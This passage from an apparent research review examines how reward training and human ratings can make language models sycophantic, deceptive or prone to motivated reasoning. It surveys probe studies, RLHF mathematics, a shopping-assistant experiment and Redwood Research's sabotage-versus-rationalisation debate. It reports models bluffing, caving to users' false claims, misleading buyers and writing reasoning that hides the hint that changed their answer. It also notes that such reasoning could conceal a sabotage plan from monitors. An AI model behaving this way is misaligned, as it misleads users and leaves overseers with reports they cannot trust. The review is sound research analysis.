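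Even if a probe detects the truth, the model may not use the information the probe detects. When Jayabahu altered a lying model's internal activity along the direction that best revealed the truth, at most two answers in 1,000 became truthful. Bottman and Oblomkov used their probe only to read their models, so their results don't show that the surviving distinction affects what the models do.

### Other models before and after reward training

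Other studies suggest that reward training often leaves information in place. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict sequences that depended on two hidden variables, then rewarded them for decisions that depended on only one. They could usually still recover the other variable from a model's internal activity, even when its decisions had stopped using that variable. Information disappeared only when they also continually shrank the model's weights throughout a long training run, and only if neither the reward nor predicting the next word required it. This fits the first reading, but the study didn't reward models for contradicting the other variable.

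Reward may mostly change the end of a model's processing, where it prepares its answer. Language models process text in a series of layers, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the largest change in any internal feature rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. Bottman and Oblomkov also read their probe at layer 27, though in a different model. Two layers earlier, the AUROC in their collapsed models was 0.99 or higher. If training mainly changed how the model prepares its answer, some of the shift at layer 27 probably comes from that change rather than from a new judgment about the statement.

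Studies agree less on whether a probe fitted before training keeps its meaning afterwards. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared the directions that best separated reasoning from memorization before and after reward training, and found an average similarity of about 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found similarities of at least 0.99 for three other concepts, including in a model that had learned to cheat its reward. Because the old probe still ranked statements well in the collapsed models, its direction had probably kept much of its meaning. Its cutoff may not have kept its meaning, because a general drift in the model's activity can shift every score without changing what the model represents as true.

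The evidence fits the first reading somewhat better, but it is narrow. The largest models had under four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The ten collapsed models all came from one starting model and learned one artificial task, so they don't amount to ten independent tests. On three-level puzzles, where the original probe was only 90% accurate, the AUROC in six collapsed models was between 0.90 and 0.95. The preprint is new, and other researchers would need to repeat the probe result on different tasks before anyone relied on it.

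A better test would require a collapsed model to act on its judgment. Asking it which of two statements is derivable wouldn't help, because a model could rank the pair correctly under either reading. Researchers could instead give it a task in which it should keep a rule if a certain statement is derivable and delete the rule if not, with no reward for either choice. If the model deleted the right rules while still calling every statement derivable, it would be saying something it doesn't believe.

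## Models trained on human approval

Bottman and Oblomkov designed a reward to favour a bluff. Companies that make AI assistants don't want to reward bluffs, but many train their models on people's ratings, and people sometimes rate a wrong answer highly. One likely result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics condemned the model for echoing users' feelings, however mistaken or harmful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites OpenAI as saying that its models changed for the worse because training gave too much weight to short-term preferences. That explanation is plausible, but it is the company's own account rather than an experimental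 result.

### How ratings come to reward agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model with a reward that predicts people's ratings, usually collected by having them compare two answers at a time. Shapira and colleagues work out when this training makes a model agree more often with users' false claims.

Suppose a user says that antibiotics cure colds and asks which one to take. One possible answer goes along with the mistake, and another corrects it. The usual formula for learning the reward is

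odds that a rater prefers agreement = e^(reward for agreeing − reward for correcting)

If 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees, the odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and agreement gets a reward about 0.41 higher. Training then tries to increase the model's reward without moving it too far from its starting point. If training does this perfectly, the result is

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × 1.5^β

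where β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting model. These are the chances of agreeing after training, for one model that began by agreeing 40% of the time and another that began at 1%:

| β | Began at 40% | Began at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 84% | 7% |
| 10 | 97% | 37% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore produce a model that nearly always agrees. The second model changes much less at first because it rarely agrees with the mistake to begin with.

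Training can make agreement rarer even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose there is one way to agree and ten equally likely ways to correct the user. Raters prefer agreement to nine of the corrections by 60% to 40%, but the tenth is so clear that 99% of them prefer it to agreement. The average reward for agreeing minus that for correcting, in log-odds, is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so training makes agreement rarer. A model that can occasionally write an excellent correction may thus become less sycophantic.

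To test whether reward models favour agreement or correction, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so the ratings behind these rewards favoured the truth more often than not. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies increased, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

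Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. In the first case, training rewards a model for saying what a rater may know to be false. In the second, it gives the model false information, as an engineer's sincere mistakes would. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, since that person already holds the mistaken view.

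They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false claim. In the example, the penalty is 0.41 and the first model stays at 40%. But this only keeps the model as sycophantic as it was before training, and somebody has to know which users are wrong before applying it.

### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

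Ratings can't be the whole explanation, because models defer to users before anyone has rated their answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Some were base models, which had only learned to predict text. Others had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and some of those had also gone through preference training.

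The researchers gave each version multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B." Every base model shifted towards the suggested option, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two suggestions, the same one had more effect on both the base model and the released model trained from it. This kind of deference therefore seems to come from learning to predict text.

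The released models nevertheless changed their answers less often than the base models did. Yao and colleagues show that this mostly reflects how firmly the models held their original answers, rather than resistance to suggestion. They measure firmness by the model's lead, the logarithm of the odds of its own answer against the suggested one. If a model gives its answer nine times the probability of the suggested one, its lead is about 2.2, and a suggestion that reduces the lead by 2.5 changes the answer. If training raises the ratio to 99, the lead becomes 4.6. A suggestion that reduces it by 4 then leaves the answer unchanged, although the suggestion has more influence than before.

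Training after the base stage made the typical lead two to 20 times as large, while accuracy on three of the four sets of questions changed by only a few points. A firmer model is harder to mislead but also harder to correct when it is wrong.

Deferring to a suggested answer can be reasonable, since a person who offers an answer is often right. Under Bayes' rule, a given piece of evidence should shift the log odds by the same amount however firmly the original answer was held, so it should overturn weakly held answers but not firm ones. This is roughly what happened when the suggestion came before the question. However, mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B"), which gives no evidence that it is correct, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

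The pattern changed when the user objected after the model answered. Three of the base models gave usable replies to "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." On the main set of questions, these three mostly kept their correct answers, and they almost always kept them on the 20% of questions where they were firmest. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

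Suggesting another answer had a stronger effect in a reply than before the question. Versions with further training followed "I think the answer is X" on 12–52% of the questions they had got right when the suggestion came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply. After such a reply, all the trained versions of one model, OLMo-2, gave up every one of their firmest answers. The released version of another, Qwen2.5, kept about three-quarters of its firmest answers, so further training doesn't have to produce this weakness.

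An objection might be slightly better evidence than a suggestion made before the model answers, because the user has seen the answer and still disagrees. But evidence should overturn weakly held answers much more often than firm ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that most of these models were complying with the user, which I think is the natural reading.

The link between this compliance and human approval is less clear. In the Tülu-3 family, the version that had only imitated examples gave in the most, and preference training reduced the compliance. In OLMo-2, compliance grew at every stage. Both results fit the mathematics above, since preference training can increase or reduce compliance depending on what the reward favours. They also mean that a developer who fixed the ratings might still have a model that gives in, perhaps because the examples it imitated were full of polite concessions.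 The study measured only the letter each model was about to write, and the models in the conversation tests had only seven or eight billion parameters.

### Claims that stop following beliefs

A model that agrees too readily might believe what it says, know it to be false, or not have the truth as a consideration at all. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure the last possibility, which is Frankfurt's indifference to truth. They estimate a model's belief by asking it a multiple-choice question and reading the probability it gives to each answer. They then compare these probabilities with what it claims when it is advising a user:

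Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of being true. Its score depends on what it then claims:

| Statements it calls true | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The first two | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The last two | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| The first and the last | 0 | 1 |
| All but the last | 0.65 | 0.35 |

An honest model scores near zero, and so does a model that always claims the opposite of what it believes, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores 1.

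Most liars say the opposite of what they believe only some of the time, though. A car salesman who knows which of his cars are faulty may call nearly all of them sound. If his few exceptions have nothing to do with the cars' condition, he scores close to 1, even though he is lying about the faulty ones. A high score is therefore good evidence that something other than belief determines the claims, but it doesn't show whether the speaker is indifferent to the truth or lying selectively.

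The main experiment used simulated shopping conversations. The model could see a table of each product's features, while the user saw only the prices and asked for a particular feature. The researchers compared models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. These are the shares of conversations in which Llama-3-8b, one of the two models, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature:

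| According to the table, the product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Might or might not have it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error of about 0.07. Liang and colleagues conclude that after training, the model still represented the facts about as accurately as before but reported them less reliably.

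When the table didn't mention the feature, the model claimed the product had it, with no fact to contradict, which fits indifference well. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, a false claim was closer to a lie, assuming the model still represented the table's contents. Neither case is much evidence of a changed belief, but the experiment was unlikely to produce one because the relevant facts were in the prompt, like the secret number in Jayabahu's game, and the model only had to read them. The experiment doesn't show what the same training would do to knowledge stored in the weights.

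After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating for satisfaction, which was the aim. But buyers were worse off, and the harm associated with paltering, or misleading people with literally true statements, nearly doubled. A rater is pleased to hear that a television has the right screen, but gives the rating before being able to check. The project page for *Machine Bullshit* recommends collecting ratings only after simulating what happens once the conversation ends. This would give raters some of the feedback that forensic psychologists rarely get about their predictions.

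Models can also become less truthful without any new training. Liang and colleagues told several models to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own interests, a position much like that of the agents who valued E-Settle. Unverified claims rose by 26 or 27 percentage points in GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because another AI model did the scoring and human judges often disagreed about what counted as bullshit.

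### Where the user's opinion takes over

If a model knew the right answer and then suppressed it to please the user, its internal activity might favor that answer at first and then shift away from it. Wang and colleagues looked for this shift in Llama 3.1 8B, which processes text in 32 layers. They applied the model's final step to its internal activity at each layer to estimate which answer it would give if it stopped there.

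In the first ten layers, the model favoured neither the correct answer nor the user's wrong one. When the prompt contained no opinion, the model came to favour the correct answer in later layers. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the model's preferences diverged from the no-opinion case between layers 16 and 19, and from about layer 19 it favoured the user's answer. It had not strongly favoured the correct answer in any earlier layer.

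This is evidence against the simplest kind of lying, in which the model works out the truth and then hides it. The user's opinion seems to shape the model's judgment as it forms, just as a student's role shaped how he read the accident file. But the method shows which answer the model is leaning towards, which can differ from what it represents as true. The models that had learned to bluff about logic puzzles also leaned towards the wrong answer, while a probe could still distinguish true statements from false ones. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Joswin and co-authors, which found that the correct answer was harder to read from a model's hidden layers when a more authoritative source had endorsed a wrong one. If that result holds up, the user's claim changes more than the wording of the answer.

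Wang and colleagues also swapped internal activity between runs with and without the opinion. The model agreed less when it received activity from a run without the opinion, and more when the swap was reversed. This shows that the activity affects the answer, but they made the swap in Llama's last layer, where replacing the activity is close to replacing the answer itself. The experiment therefore reveals little about how the opinion reached that layer.

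Two other results suggest that the models weren't simply treating the opinion as evidence. Agreement barely changed when users described themselves as beginners or experts, although an expert's opinion should count for more. Agreement was also higher on average when the opinion was stated in the first person than when the prompt attributed a similar opinion to someone else. However, Yao and colleagues found that models give more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger, so models can take expertise into account. Perhaps users' descriptions of themselves affect models less than descriptions of a third party do.

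None of this changes the model's weights. In a new conversation without the opinion, the same model generally returns to its original answer. Ren and colleagues treat a model's answer under neutral questioning as its belief, so its agreement with the user would count as a lie. That seems too harsh when the prompt contains possible evidence. A temporary change of judgment fits the layer results better, though they can't rule out that the model represents the truth somewhere else and doesn't use it.

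The study also can't show whether human approval caused any of this, because it compared prompts rather than stages of training, and some of its seven models, such as Pythia, had no preference training.

### Reasoning that defends a settled answer

In the tests by Liang and colleagues, asking GPT-4o mini to write out its reasoning before answering increased its empty rhetoric by about 21 percentage points and its paltering by about 12. Kunda similarly suspected that extra effort can strengthen a bias.

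*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested whether a model's answer is partly settled before the reasoning starts. The researchers gave three small models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to each option in turn. In one example, a model answered A. When a hidden label marked B as correct, it answered B and wrote reasoning for B that never mentioned the label. The researchers call such a switch motivated reasoning.

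They then trained probes to predict whether the model would switch to the hinted answer, using its internal activity after it had read the question but before it wrote anything. Given one case with a switch and one without, the probes identified the switch 65–82% of the time, which is well above guessing but far from reliable.

After the model had finished reasoning, a probe could distinguish cases where the model had switched its answer because of the hint from cases where it would have chosen that answer anyway. The probe did this better than GPT-5 nano, another AI model, which read the full written reasoning. The researchers had excluded cases where the reasoning openly mentioned the hint, so the text contained little evidence of the hint's influence. In one of the models, Qwen-3-8B, a probe could identify the hinted option almost perfectly at the start of the reasoning, hardly better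 than chance in the middle, and almost perfectly again near the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint as it prepared its answer.

The early signal might mean that the model had already chosen its answer and then defended it. But a model uncertain between two answers is also more likely to switch, so the probes could be detecting that uncertainty instead. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features cause the switch.

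Their label is also broader than motivated reasoning as the term is used for people. Nobody rewarded the models for following the hint, and because the hints covered every option, some pointed to the correct answer. Changing one's mind after an expert's suggestion can be sensible. The fault is writing an argument that leaves out the suggestion, which resembles the illusion of objectivity that Kunda described. The results don't show whether the model represented its new answer as true, so we can't tell from them whether the argument was sincere.

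Even so, the models were most vulnerable under some of the same conditions as the human experts. The most effective hint attributed an answer to the model and asked the model to explain it, which is roughly the position of an auditor who has already approved last year's accounts. The models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and followed them more often on common-sense questions, much as forensic psychologists were more biased on the instrument that required more judgment.

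Reward can make this kind of reasoning more common. In a study by Howe and Carroll, training that conflicted with later instructions increased a model's self-justifying reasoning.

### Motivated reasoning or sabotage

In April 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the misbehaviour of current models looks more like motivated reasoning than deliberate sabotage. A saboteur would do a task badly on purpose to serve its own aims, whereas a motivated reasoner would cut a corner, find a reason why that was acceptable, and report success.

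The experiments with approval fit this view in one respect. The models' errors follow whatever the reward or the user favours, and change direction when that changes. A model that agrees with two users' opposite mistakes doesn't seem to be pursuing a plan against either of them.

The evidence that these models are sincere is weak. The shopping assistants look indifferent or dishonest, and the models that dropped firm answers look compliant. Calling all of this motivated reasoning suggests that the models believe their excuses, but few of these experiments tested whether they do. The label might also lead a developer to choose the wrong remedy. Better evidence can help a sincere reasoner, but a model that already represents the truth and doesn't report it needs a different reward.

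The written reasoning is also poor evidence against sabotage, even when it is full of excuses and contains no plan for it. A model that can leave out the hint that changed its answer could presumably leave out such a plan too. Most of these experiments also used small models on short tasks, where sabotage would have achieved very little.

Both explanations can also be true of the same system at different times. The auditor in the account of moral seduction went from a borderline judgment to a cover-up without ever deciding to become a fraud. Similarly, training that rewards a model for passing off a small failure as a success might later reward it for hiding a larger one. Whether this happens is an open question. The experiments described here mostly covered single answers or short exchanges and weren't designed to answer it.
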